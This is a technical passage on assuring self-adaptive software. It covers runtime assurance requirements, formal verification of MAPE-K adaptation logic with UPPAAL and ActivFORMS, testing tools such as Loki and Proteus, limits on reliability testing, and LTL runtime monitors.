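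| Producing and integrating evidence | 4. Keep deriving new evidence. 5. Integrate it into the assurance argument. | The evidence describes an earlier configuration, or new results go into a log without affecting any claim. |
| Combining human and automatic work | 6. Combine evidence from experts with evidence the system computes, where both are needed. | The system acts before an expert has made a judgement on which the argument depends. |
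| Assuring the assurance tools | 7. Provide evidence for the components, human activities and processes that carry out requirements 1 to 6. | The argument takes the reliability of a monitor, model checker or review procedure for granted. |
| Being timely, non-intrusive and auditable | 8. Update the argument in time. 9. Keep the overhead from affecting operation. 10. Let people inspect the evidence and argument. | The system enters a situation the argument does not cover, the checks slow its useful work, or investigators cannot reconstruct why it judged a configuration acceptable. |

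The medical-assistance system shows why a reviewer should consider uncertainties together. Its limit on the probability that an analysis leads to a failed alarm is 0.005. If only the alarm service's failure rate rises, from 4% to 4.1%, the probability is about 0.0049. If only the share of results that call for an alarm rises, from 0.12 to 0.124, it is about 0.00495. The system meets its limit in either case, but if both changes happen together, the probability is about 0.0051, which exceeds the limit.

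Margins of error matter just as much. With its other figures unchanged, the system meets the limit only if the alarm service's failure rate is below about 4.17%. Suppose the monitor has recorded four failures in 100 calls. The estimated rate of 4% is below that threshold, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%, so a reviewer should not accept this as evidence that the system meets the requirement.

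Weyns and colleagues illustrate human evidence with a system that is about to replace a faulty service. A user may want to read the new supplier's service agreement first and judge it by a subjective standard that software cannot easily apply. The user's acceptance then becomes part of the evidence. The requirement for human evidence is conditional because other systems may have no claims that need such a judgement.

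The requirement to assure the tools would have applied to the runtime check that blanked the pilots' displays on the American Airlines A300. The check's designers needed evidence that a genuine roll rate could never exceed the threshold they set.

Timeliness is hard to satisfy strictly. Weyns and colleagues want the system to finish updating the argument before it does anything the previous version did not cover. The system can do this when it starts the change itself, because it can wait, as the underwater vehicle does at launch. But if a sensor slows during the mission, the vehicle is already moving in conditions for which it has not checked its configuration, and its stopping rule allows it 2 seconds to find a suitable one. The reviewer needs a separate argument that travelling without adequate measurements for that long is tolerable.

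Weyns and colleagues also require that assurance work not affect the system's operation at all, while de Lemos and colleagues require only that it not compromise operation. The weaker requirement is more realistic because any check uses some computing power.

### Comparing different approaches

The checklist helps a reviewer decide whether a method is adequate. To compare methods, Weyns and colleagues propose 13 benchmark criteria under four headings:

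- **Capabilities.** How well does the method handle changes to the requirements or the system, inaccurate or incomplete models, trade-offs between the quality of evidence and its cost, changes in user behaviour, and changes of adaptation strategy (such as one strategy interrupting another)?
- **Basis of the evidence.** Does it rely on past data, predictions, a combination of the two, or human judgement?
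- **Stringency.** Is the type of evidence strong enough for the system's purpose? A safety-critical system may need a formal proof where a consumer product needs only statistics.
- **Performance.** How long does the method take, what computing resources does it use, and how does its complexity limit the problems it can handle?

Under the second heading, Weyns and colleagues ask researchers to assess whether any past data they rely on predicts future behaviour, and to measure the accuracy of any predictions they rely on.

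They demonstrate some of the criteria on the medical-assistance system, this time requiring a failure rate below 0.02 and an average cost below 8 cents per use. They compare two methods of checking possible configurations at runtime. One computes exact results from a Markov chain, and the other estimates them from repeated simulations of a model. Simulation was faster and scaled better with the number of available services, while the exact method gave stricter guarantees.

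Weyns and colleagues tested the simulation method at four settings, in five-hour runs with about 1,000 requests per hour. The mean failure rate stayed below 0.02 at every setting. They describe the most demanding setting as guaranteeing no violations with 95% confidence, but this is hard to reconcile with its margin of error of 0.05. If the method estimates a failure rate of 0.01, the true rate could be as high as 0.06, three times the limit of 0.02. The failure rates they observed are better evidence that the system met its requirement than the method's estimates are. Reducing the margin to 0.005 would solve the problem, but a tenfold reduction generally takes about 100 times as many simulations.

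### Evidence from industry

Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to complete a survey on how companies use self-adaptation between November 2020 and July 2022. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) reports that 184 completed it, of whom 100 had worked with a concrete self-adaptive system. The proportion was almost the same, 62 out of 113, in the partial data they had published earlier in *Preliminary Results of a Survey on the Use of Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022). The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these proportions probably overstate how common self-adaptation is in industry as a whole.

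In the survey by Weyns and colleagues, 86 participants described a type of adaptation. The most common were auto-scaling, which adds or removes computing resources (33 mentions), and auto-tuning (28). Another 22 used software only to monitor and analyse, and may have left the other steps to people. Practitioners mainly wanted to optimise performance and automate tasks, and less often used self-adaptation to handle changes in business goals.

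A mistake in auto-scaling usually makes a service slow or expensive, and an operator can often reverse it. Weyns and colleagues accept in their work on perpetual assurances that ordinary testing with simple runtime checks may be enough for such a system. Widespread auto-scaling shows that feedback loops work in practice, but it is therefore weak evidence that companies can meet all ten requirements for a system that lives depend on.

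Of the ten, observation has the clearest industrial support, since the companies in the survey routinely monitor their systems. Support for quantifying uncertainty and deriving new evidence from formal models comes mostly from laboratory exemplars such as the simulated vehicle and the medical-assistance system. These methods work best when engineers know the structure of the model and only its parameters vary. Weyns and colleagues consider uncertainty about new goals or previously unknown parts of the system largely unsolved.

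The medical exemplar includes harder cases that would test this. In one, a new supplier appears. In another, a new type of service that informs a patient's relatives of an alarm becomes available, and the system has to add it to its workflow. The comparison of the two checking methods covers only failing services and changing failure rates.

Researchers have also demonstrated ways to integrate new evidence. Calinescu and colleagues did this for the simulated vehicle with ENTRUST, a method that updates an assurance case at runtime. Weyns and colleagues point to ActivFORMS as a way to combine human and automatic work, since it lets experts load new models of the adaptation logic into a running system.

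Assuring the tools has less support. Weyns and colleagues do not report that either model checker in their comparison was certified for runtime use. They measured how long the checks took, which is relevant to timeliness, but only in the exemplar. An auditor would also need to follow the resulting argument, and de Lemos and colleagues still considered the process for maintaining such an argument throughout a system's life insufficiently understood.

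## Verifying the adaptation logic with formal models that can be executed

The adaptation logic, such as the underwater vehicle's stopping rule, is usually the easiest part of self-adaptive software to prove things about before deployment. Its steps stay the same when conditions change, and a model of them is small enough for a model checker to explore completely.

Every system built around the MAPE-K loop follows much the same steps, so engineers can reuse models and properties across systems. *MAPE-K Formal Templates to Rigorously Design Behaviors for Self-Adaptive Systems* provides templates for both. Calinescu and colleagues list nine properties that any adaptation logic should have, and Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) list twelve in *ActivFORMS*. The table gives the main ones, each with an invented fault that would violate it.

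| Property | Example of a fault that violates it |
|---|---|
| The logic never deadlocks. | The planner and the executor each wait for a signal from the other. |
| Whenever analysis is needed, it takes place. | The monitor sends its signal while the analyser is busy, and the signal is lost. |
| Whenever the planner completes a plan, the executor carries it out. | The executor has no instructions for one type of step. |
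| Whenever the analysis runs out of time, the logic selects the fail-safe configuration. | The analyser keeps waiting for results. |
| The logic can reach the fail-safe configuration. | The conditions for selecting it can never all be true together. |

Explicit time limits make adaptation logic easier to check. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes recovery logic with a budget for each stage, timeouts and thresholds for confirming a recovery, and calls the logic "structurally well suited" to probabilistic model checking. This suggests that a check is feasible, but it is much weaker evidence than a successful check.

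### Four communicating timed automata

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. Formally, it is a tuple (*L*, *l*₀, *C*, *A*, *E*, *I*), where *L* is a finite set of locations, *l*₀ is the starting location, *C* is a set of clocks, *A* is a set of actions, *E* is a set of edges between locations, and *I* assigns each location a condition called an invariant. All the clocks advance at the same rate, and taking an edge can reset some of them to zero.

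An edge can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true for the automaton to take the edge. An invariant is a condition that must stay true while the automaton is in a location. Unlike a guard, an invariant can force the automaton to move. For example, if a location's invariant is *time* ≤ 2, the automaton has to leave before the clock passes 2. Without invariants or a similar mechanism, an automaton could wait forever, and engineers could not prove that anything eventually happens.

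Automata communicate through channels. When one takes an edge marked startAnalysis!, another takes an edge marked startAnalysis? at the same moment. On an ordinary channel, the sender has to wait if no automaton is ready to receive the signal.

Calinescu and colleagues modelled the underwater vehicle's adaptation logic as four automata in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata:

- **Monitor.** It waits for a signal that a sensor's reading rate has changed. If the change is large enough to matter, it sends startAnalysis!.
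- **Analyser.** It asks a separate verification program to evaluate the configurations and selects the cheapest one that qualifies. If none qualifies or 2 seconds pass, it selects zero speed. It sends startPlanning! if the selected configuration differs from the current one.
- **Planner.** It lists the necessary steps, which are to switch on any additional sensors, switch off those no longer needed, and then adjust the speed.
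- **Executor.** It sends the corresponding commands to the vehicle.

In UPPAAL, engineers can check that the executor carries out every plan. In temporal logic, the property is

A□ (Planner.PlanCreated → A◇ Executor.PlanExecuted)

Here A means "on every possible run", □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula means that whenever the planner reaches the location PlanCreated, the executor eventually reaches PlanExecuted, however the run continues.

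If an engineer forgets to give the executor an edge for switching sensors off, UPPAAL will find a run in which the planner produces a plan containing that step. The executor then gets stuck before reaching PlanExecuted, so the property is false.

However, the formula mentions only locations, so an executor that skipped a step and went straight to PlanExecuted would still satisfy it. Weyns and Iftikhar therefore add properties about the content of plans. In a sensor network, for example, they check that if a plan sets the transmission power of a particular link to 5, the executor eventually applies that setting.

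UPPAAL also needs models of everything the adaptation logic communicates with, so engineers write stubs, simple automata that stand in for the sensors, the verification program and the managed system. The proof covers only the behaviour that the stubs produce. If the stub for the verification program always answers immediately, the analysis never runs out of time, so any property about what happens after a timeout is trivially true. Weyns and Iftikhar guard against this by also checking that some run reaches the fail-safe strategy, written E◇ Planner.UseFailSafeStrategy, where E means "on at least one run". This check shows that the stubs exercise that part of the logic, but not that the logic uses the fail-safe strategy every time it should.

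### How ActivFORMS runs the verified models

If a programmer reads a verified model and writes the adaptation logic by hand, the program may differ from the model and the proof may not apply to it. ActivFORMS, short for "Active Formal Models for Self-adaptation", avoids this by running the model itself. (ENTRUST, the method Calinescu and colleagues used for the underwater vehicle, reuses this approach and its automata.) Weyns and Iftikhar divide the method into four stages:

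1. **Design and verify.** Engineers complete templates for the four automata, write the stubs and check the properties in UPPAAL. They also build quality models, which predict how well each configuration would perform, and test the predictions against what experts expect.
2. **Deploy.** A virtual machine, which is a program that executes models, loads the verified automata. It converts them into a graph of locations and edges, and turns their guards and updates into tasks it can perform. Engineers write and test the connections to the managed system, and set how much real time one unit of model time represents.
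3. **Adapt.** The running automata put current measurements into the quality models, estimate each configuration's performance from repeated simulations, and select one that meets the goals.
4. **Evolve.** Engineers verify a new version of the automata and load it while the system is running.

Engineers still have to verify the automata they complete from the templates, because any code they add could introduce faults. In their main example, Weyns and Iftikhar reused 94.5% of the graphical elements, but 84.2% of the code behind those elements was new. Verifying the completed automata took 1.55 seconds on average, and UPPAAL explored between 731 and 3,158 states, depending on the property.

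An update manager can replace the adaptation logic during operation. It waits until all four automata are in their waiting locations, when no adaptation is in progress. The virtual machine then stops the automata, saves their state and starts queuing incoming signals. It loads the new automata, copies the values of variables that both versions share, and initialises the other variables. Finally, it starts the new automata and processes the queued signals in order of arrival.

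UPPAAL checks the new automata from their own initial state, but after an update they start with values copied from the old ones. If the new automata could never have produced those values themselves, the proof does not cover what they do next. Weyns and Iftikhar make the designer responsible for transferring state and handling queued messages, and say that these problems generally need human intervention. The method does not support updates that require changes to the managed system.

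### The DeltaIoT evaluation

Weyns and Iftikhar evaluated ActivFORMS on DeltaIoT, a network of 15 battery-powered sensor devices, called motes, on the KU Leuven campus in Belgium. The motes detect people, read access cards and measure temperature. They send their data by radio to a central gateway, often through other motes. Interference changes over time, and so does the amount of data, because some motes transmit only when somebody moves.

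The network runs in 9.5-minute cycles. The adaptation logic can change each mote's transmission power and, where a mote has two possible next stops, how it splits its packets between them. It sets each link to the lowest power that should give a clear signal. The possible splits then give 6³ = 216 configurations.

The network had to keep average packet loss over 12 hours to at most 10% and use as little energy as possible. If the logic finds no suitable configuration, its fail-safe is to transmit at full power and send every packet by every available route. This drains the batteries faster but keeps the system working, unlike the underwater vehicle's fail-safe, which is to stop.

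Weyns and Iftikhar compared ActivFORMS with two alternatives. The first used these fail-safe settings permanently, which is similar to common industrial practice, and the second was a version that used the model checker PRISM to analyse each configuration exhaustively. Each run on the real network lasted 12 hours.

| Method | Average packet loss | Average energy use (coulombs) | Average adaptation time |
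|---|---|---|---|
| ActivFORMS | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |
| Exhaustive analysis | 6.1% | 13.3 | 480 seconds |
| Permanent full power | 2.6% | 17.2 | Not applicable |

All three met the packet-loss limit. ActivFORMS used about 27% less energy than permanent full power but lost more packets. The exhaustive version performed slightly worse than ActivFORMS because it could check only about 8 of the 216 configurations in the 8 minutes allowed, so it usually missed the best one.

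These figures are good evidence for estimating performance by simulation when time is short. They provide little evidence about the benefit of proving the adaptation logic correct, because the exhaustive version used the same analyser with a different model checker. Measuring that benefit would require comparing verified and unverified adaptation logic, for example by counting the faults in each.

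In another test, Weyns and Iftikhar replaced the logic after 12 hours to add a requirement that average latency stay below 5% of the cycle time. Latency fell from 18.6% to a level too low to measure. Packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%, energy use from 12.47 to 12.72 coulombs, and the time spent checking configurations from 24 to 46 seconds. The test shows that an update can work on a real network, but it covered only one update to one system.

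### Code generation and synthesis

Engineers can also generate a program automatically from a verified model. Weyns and Iftikhar cite Zhang and Cheng's method for doing this with models written as Petri nets, in which tokens move between places to represent a system's changing state. Zhang and Cheng then use tests derived from the model to check that the program matches it.

Engineers must trust the code generator if they generate code from a model, or the virtual machine if they execute the model directly. Calinescu and colleagues prefer a virtual machine because they don't have to build a translator and gather evidence that the translator is correct. They still need evidence about the virtual machine, but they can reuse that evidence for other systems. A virtual machine also makes it easier to replace the model while the system is running. However, engineers can review and test generated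 code like any other program, which may suit a certifier who expects to examine source code.

With synthesis, engineers specify what the adaptation logic must achieve and how its surroundings can behave, and an algorithm computes logic that satisfies the specification by construction. Weyns and Iftikhar describe how Nahabedian and colleagues synthesise a controller to manage the change from an old specification to a new one. The controller guides the system to a state where the update can safely begin, and guarantees that the update eventually happens.

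Synthesis removes design errors, but engineers must trust the algorithm, and the specification becomes more important. When engineers write a model and its required properties separately, a mistake in one may show up as a conflict with the other. With synthesis, there is no separately written model to reveal such a mistake, so the result may not satisfy a requirement that the engineers forgot to specify. They also still need a virtual machine or code generator to run the result.

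### What the proof leaves to trust

The proof about the automata applies to the running system only if the virtual machine executes them correctly, and the evidence for this comes from tests. Iftikhar and Weyns describe ten groups of tests in *Test Suite ActivFORMS Virtual Machine*, covering features such as loops, signals, arrays and time constraints. In each test, they compare the virtual machine's execution of a small model with a run saved from UPPAAL's simulator. These tests are sensible evidence, but they cannot cover every combination of features, and one fault in the virtual machine could invalidate several proved properties.

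Timing is harder to reproduce. In a timed automaton, clocks are exact and transitions take no time, but on a real computer every calculation takes time and other programs can delay it. This difference hardly matters to a sensor network that has minutes to adapt, but it could matter to a vehicle that has to stop within seconds. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude real-time systems from the scope of ActivFORMS.

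As with the underwater vehicle's motor, the proof does not cover cases where the managed system fails to carry out the commands it receives. On the real network, a mote might miss a command because of the same interference that made the change necessary. DeltaIoT's analyser partly addresses this by comparing the network's actual settings with those it last ordered and treating any difference as a reason to adapt again. It can detect a missed command in a later cycle, but it cannot make a broken mote respond.

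The adaptation logic must also remain connected to the system it manages. *Fancy Some Chips for Your TeaStore?* (2025), which models the control of an adaptable system, describes the Adaptiflow framework, which can move the work of the MAPE-K loop to a third-party server. The system then depends on that server being available, which a proof about the loop does not guarantee.

The most serious limitation is that correct adaptation logic can make a bad decision if its quality models are wrong. Weyns and Iftikhar therefore also call for testing or simulating the whole system. The evidence for the quality models is weaker than the proof about the automata. In one test before deployment, the packet-loss model gave a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 17%, and the designers checked the model by comparing the average with what experts expected.

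In the DeltaIoT example, the logic once selected a configuration with a predicted packet loss of 9.5%, just under the 10% limit. The evaluation's settings allowed an error of one percentage point with 90% confidence, so even with an accurate model the true loss could easily have been 10.5%. It could have been higher if the model had also underestimated interference. Every property that UPPAAL had proved would still have held while the network lost too many packets. The analyser would have finished on time, the planner would have chosen the best configuration according to its estimates, and the executor would have carried out the whole plan.

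## Testing against environments the designers did not foresee

Correct adaptation logic can still make bad decisions, so engineers also test the whole system by running the adaptation logic and the managed system together in a real or simulated environment.

### Why self-adaptive software is hard to test

Self-adaptive software responds to its surroundings as well as to its users, so the environment is part of the test input. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* gives the example of a web application that chooses among servers whose performance differs and changes over time. To test it, engineers must decide both what users request and how the servers behave. Timing also matters, because a server failing while the application is switching to it tests a different situation from a server that failed a minute earlier.

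The tester also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For self-adaptive software, the right output can change with the configuration and the conditions. For example, the underwater vehicle's best speed falls when its sensor slows, so a test that always expects the original speed would fail a vehicle that had adapted correctly.

Testers can get around this oracle problem by calculating the expected result from a model. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (2018) proposes describing both test inputs and expected results with the models that feedback loops commonly use at runtime. However, a mistake in a shared model can cause the same error in the adaptation logic and the test. Testers can also check properties that should hold in every configuration, such as never sending a request to a server that is switched off. These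 checks need no separate oracle for each configuration, but they are of little use for judging whether the system chose a good configuration.

Finally, passing a test may provide no evidence about the next configuration, which may contain components that the test never ran. *Towards Change Propagating Test Models In Autonomic and Adaptive Systems* therefore calls for validating changes after each adaptation. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2019) argue that every step of testing should become self-adaptive, with a pool of test cases that evolves alongside the system. This keeps the tests relevant, but a test that changes to match the system may stop detecting its faults.

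### Searching for unusual conditions with Loki

*Automatically Exploring How Uncertainty Impacts Behavior of Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, Jensen and colleagues) introduced Loki, a tool that searches for combinations of conditions under which a system behaves unexpectedly. Loki needs a version of the system that runs in simulation and, for each goal, a utility function that scores how well the system satisfies the goal, from 0 (violated) to 1 (fully satisfied).

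Loki uses novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that rewards results for being different:

1. Engineers list the sources of uncertainty, with a range of likelihoods and severities for each.
2. Loki generates a set of environments within those ranges, runs the system in each and records the utility scores.
3. It calculates how much each run's scores differ from those of the most similar runs, including runs saved earlier.
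4. It saves the most novel environments in an archive, then creates new ones by recombining and randomly altering existing ones.
5. After a set number of rounds, engineers examine the archive.

The novelty of a run *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ*ₖ*:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*)

The distance between two runs is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores on each goal. Suppose a system has two goals and a run scores 0.9 and 0.2 on them. If its two nearest neighbours score (0.9, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2), the distances are 0.6 and 0.4, so the run's novelty is their average, 0.5.

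In one experiment, Loki searched for problems in a simulated network of 15 to 30 servers that store copies of one another's data. The network can switch links on and off to stay connected. Loki could make links, servers and sensors fail, and could delay, drop or corrupt messages. Each of 25 trials covered 300 environments.

About 62% of the archived environments caused the network to violate its requirement to keep data available. In one, link failures split the network into three parts. New data then arrived at an isolated server, which failed before passing the data on, so the network lost that data permanently.

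Loki also found latent behaviours, which satisfy the requirements in a way that engineers may not want. The network sometimes reconfigured so often to stay connected that its servers spent much of their time paused. All the data still arrived, so a pass/fail test would have missed the problem, but delivery took about 24 simulation steps longer.

A random search found violations in about 143 of its 300 environments per trial, but most of the resulting behaviours were similar. Its median novelty was 28, compared with 96 for Loki. This comparison favours Loki because Loki is designed to maximise novelty. Loki found more varied behaviour, but the comparison does not show that it found more separate faults.

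### Tests that adapt during operation

A test written before deployment can become outdated. *Mitigating Uncertainty at Design Time and Run Time to Address Assurance* (Fredericks, 2015) describes Veritas, a tool that adjusts the expected values in individual tests while the system runs. *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Fredericks and Cheng) describes Proteus, which selects the tests to run and invokes Veritas when a test needs adjusting.

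In one of Fredericks's examples, a test checks that a robot vacuum cleaner can detect a liquid spill from 0.5 metres away. If the robot's sensing range has shortened, Veritas can lower the required distance, but not below 0.3 metres, because the designers consider anything shorter unsafe. Veritas makes one altered copy of a test at a time and keeps whichever version fits current conditions better. This method needs little enough computation to run during operation, but it may not find the best value.

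Neither tool may change tests of safety, fail-safe or other invariant requirements. For the vacuum cleaner, these include a test that it cuts its power if it falls off a ledge. For the other tests, the tools compare each result with the utility score of a related goal:

| Test result | Related goal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Satisfied | Stop running the test until the system next reconfigures |
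| Fail | Violated | Reconfigure the system |
| Pass | Violated | Reconfigure the system and adjust the test |
| Fail | Satisfied | Adjust the test |

The utility functions therefore act as the oracle, and Fredericks assumes that they are correct. That assumption matters because the tools count a goal as violated only when its score is exactly 0. If the score has fallen to 0.05, a failing test may be an accurate early warning, but the tools will treat it as mistaken and relax it. The limit on each expected value restricts how much harm this can do.

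Fredericks and Cheng evaluated Proteus in 50 runs of a simulated data-copying network like the one in the Loki experiment. Of its 36 tests, 29 could adapt. Compared with a fixed test plan, Proteus ran significantly fewer tests, including fewer irrelevant ones, and the results disagreed with the goals less often. Part of the drop in disagreement comes from the method itself, since adjusting a test to match current conditions makes disagreement less likely even if the original test was right. Fredericks and Cheng acknowledge that they measured the relevance of the tests and not how well the tests uncovered faults.

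There is better evidence of fault detection for eCAT, a tool by Nguyen and colleagues that Fredericks also describes. It inserts deliberate faults into copies of a program and evolves tests that detect them. In a program that looks up bibliographic information, eCAT found more bugs than random testing, especially bugs that were hard to find or slow to appear.

### Testing in the field

Field testing runs tests on a system while it is in service. Engineers do not have to simulate the environment, but the tests can disturb the system's work. In Fredericks and Cheng's simulated network, a run took 13.8 seconds on average without the testing framework and 23.0 seconds with testing, an increase of about 67%. Most of the extra time came from the framework rather than from running or adapting the tests. Memory use hardly changed.

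The network reconfigured itself 23.0 times per run with testing and 19.2 times without. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not prove that testing had no effect. Fredericks and Cheng found that testing delayed the calculation of the utility scores, so the scores described slightly different moments. Such a delay could matter in a system with tight deadlines. Some tests would also have direct consequences. For example, a test of a currency-trading system might place a real order.

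Fredericks prefers to test the live system because this finds faults in the system people use, but warns that the tests must not harm its normal operation. Testing a copy avoids this risk. Fredericks describes DiCE, which clones the current state of a distributed system and explores how the clone responds to different inputs. In a case study, DiCE explored how faults can spread through the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks.

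Engineers can also test an adaptation before it goes live. The FiGA framework does this for running Java programs by repeating earlier tests to check that the adaptation has not broken existing functions. Because time is limited, *Model-Based Regression Test Selection for Validating Runtime Adaptation of Software Systems* adds a method for choosing which tests to repeat.

### How many tests are enough

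Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing each test, and the tests are independent and represent the conditions it will meet in service. The probability that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996), rounded up. Engineers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.001.

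Doing this for each of the underwater vehicle's 147 configurations takes 441,000 tests, or about 306 days at sea if each test lasts a minute. Even then, engineers have 95% confidence in each bound separately, not in all 147 together. A simple correction for this raises the number to about 8,000 tests per configuration, or nearly 1.2 million in total.

Engineers could instead run 3,000 tests of the whole vehicle and let the adaptation logic choose configurations as it would in service. The results bound the average failure probability but provide little evidence about rarely used configurations. If the vehicle uses a configuration in one test out of 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 tests will include it. If sea conditions change and the vehicle begins to use that configuration most of the time, the bound no longer applies.

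Loki is useful for finding faults, but its environments cannot be used to estimate a failure probability, because Loki selects them for being unusual. Such an estimate requires a random sample of realistic conditions.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Safety-critical software often needs a failure probability far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A tester with one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

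Reliability growth models predict a program's reliability from how its failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If this trend continued and the program received 10 inputs per second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the reliability requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

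These calculations assume a constant failure probability. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. Self-adaptive software is likely to have this problem, since each configuration can have its own failure probability.

The argument is weaker for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. Testing may therefore be more practical for adaptation logic that makes decisions only occasionally, provided testers can run it much faster than real time. But Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually need longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to check the outputs.

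Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. These positions are compatible because Butler and Finelli object to claims of extreme reliability, not to all measurement.

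Engineers can reduce the number of tests they need by combining them with prior evidence. Suppose proofs and design reviews make them 90% confident that a configuration has no faults. For the remaining 10%, they assume a failure probability just above 0.001. By Bayes' theorem, about 750 tests without a failure then raise their confidence that the probability is below 0.001 to 95%. This is a quarter of the tests they would need without the prior evidence, but the result depends on the initial 90%. For a target such as 10⁻⁹, no practical number of tests changes the initial confidence much, so almost all of the assurance has to come from the proofs and reviews.

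Engineers can also reduce the number of tests by grouping similar configurations. If the vehicle's software behaves similarly within each of three speed ranges, its 7 sensor combinations give 21 groups and 63,000 tests. Test results alone cannot show that the software behaves similarly throughout a range, because a fault might appear at only one speed. Engineers therefore need other evidence, which a proof or an inspection of the code may provide.

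### Conditions the generator cannot produce

Loki can test only the kinds and ranges of uncertainty that engineers specify. In the network experiment, they set the probability of link failure to a maximum of 15%. Loki could combine such failures with other problems in ways nobody had considered, but it could not try a failure rate of 30%. It also could not test what happens when the servers' clocks disagree, because it had no setting for clocks.

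The 3/*n* bound has the same limitation. A million passes in a simulator with perfect clocks place no bound on failures caused by faulty clocks. Ramirez, Jensen and Cheng (2012) write in *A Taxonomy of Uncertainty for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* that it is often infeasible to anticipate every condition a system will meet, so engineers should expect any generator to miss some.

More flexible generators can narrow these gaps. A 2026 method for testing autonomous vehicles uses novelty search to evolve programs that drive another vehicle nearby, instead of choosing values for a fixed list of conditions. The other vehicle can make manoeuvres that no engineer has written down, but the method cannot produce a flooded road if the simulator does not model water. Asking a language model to propose environments would not remove this limit, because the simulator would still have to reproduce them.

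## Choosing properties that a runtime monitor can decide

A runtime monitor checks a system in the conditions it meets in service, including ones that engineers did not anticipate or could not produce in tests. It reads the execution trace as it grows and reports whether a property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Some properties stay undecided however long the monitor runs, so engineers have to choose and word properties carefully.

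A monitor checks only the run it observes, so it can be used on systems that nobody has modelled, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. However, it provides no evidence about runs that did not occur. If the underwater vehicle's sensors work normally throughout a mission, a monitor for its stopping rule reports no violation, but the engineers still don't know whether the vehicle would have stopped if a sensor had failed.

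### Linear temporal logic

Engineers often write the property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL treats a run as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, some basic statements are true, such as "the system places an order", and the others are false. Formulas combine these statements with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "implies" (→), and with four operators about time:

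- **X φ ("next")**: φ is true at the next step.
- **φ U ψ ("until")**: ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- **F φ ("eventually")**: φ is true now or at some later step. This is short for *true* U φ.
- **G φ ("always")**: φ is true now and at every later step. This is short for ¬F ¬φ.

F and G mean the same as ◇ and □ in the UPPAAL formula for the vehicle's adaptation logic. LTL doesn't need UPPAAL's A and E, because an LTL formula describes one run at a time.

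LTL defines truth for infinite runs, but a monitor has only a finite trace, which may not be enough to decide whether a property holds. For example, if a trading system has placed no orders so far, the trace does not settle whether "the system never places an order" is true.

### Three-valued verdicts

Bauer and colleagues solve this by considering every way the trace could continue. For a finite trace *u* and a formula φ, the verdict is:

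- **true** if every endless continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- **false** if no endless continuation of *u* satisfies φ
- **undecided (?)** if some continuations satisfy φ and others do not.

Suppose the currency-trading system must place no order until it has verified a configuration. In LTL, this is

¬order U verified

| Trace so far | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| idle, idle | ? | Either event could still come first. |
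| idle, verified | True | Nothing that happens later matters. |
| idle, verified, order | True | The verification came first. |
| idle, order | False | The order came first. |
| idle, order, verified | False | The verification came too late. |
| idle, then both in one step | True | "Until" restricts only the steps before the verification. |

A verdict of true or false is final, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one. The last row may not be what the engineers intended. If they want the verification to come strictly before the order, they can write ¬order U (verified ∧ ¬order), where ∧ means "and".

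The formula also covers only the first verification. If the adaptation logic switches to another supplier the next day, the monitor has already stopped and will not object to orders placed through an unverified configuration. For self-adaptive software, a more useful property is

G (change → (¬order U verified))

which requires a new verification after every change of configuration.

### Building the monitor

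Bauer and colleagues generate the monitor from the formula in six steps:

1. **Negate.** Write down the formula and its negation.
2. **Translate.** Turn each into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts an endless run if it can follow the run while visiting an accepting state infinitely often.
3. **Check for emptiness.** For each state of each automaton, determine whether the automaton accepts any endless run from there. Call the state live if it does.
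4. **Read finite traces.** Treat a finite trace as acceptable to an automaton if the trace can lead to a live state. This means that at least one continuation satisfies the corresponding formula.
5. **Determinise.** A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves for the same event. Replace it with a machine whose states are sets of the original states, so that each event leads to exactly one next state.
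6. **Combine.** Run the two machines side by side as a single machine, called their product. Its verdict is false if the formula's automaton can no longer be in a live state, true if the negation's automaton can no longer be in one, and undecided otherwise. Finally, merge equivalent states to make the monitor as small as possible.

For ¬order U verified, the automata for the formula and its negation both start in a waiting state. An order without a verification leaves the formula's automaton with no possible move, so the verdict is false. If a verification comes first, the negation's automaton has no possible move, so the verdict is true. The finished monitor has three states, one for each verdict.

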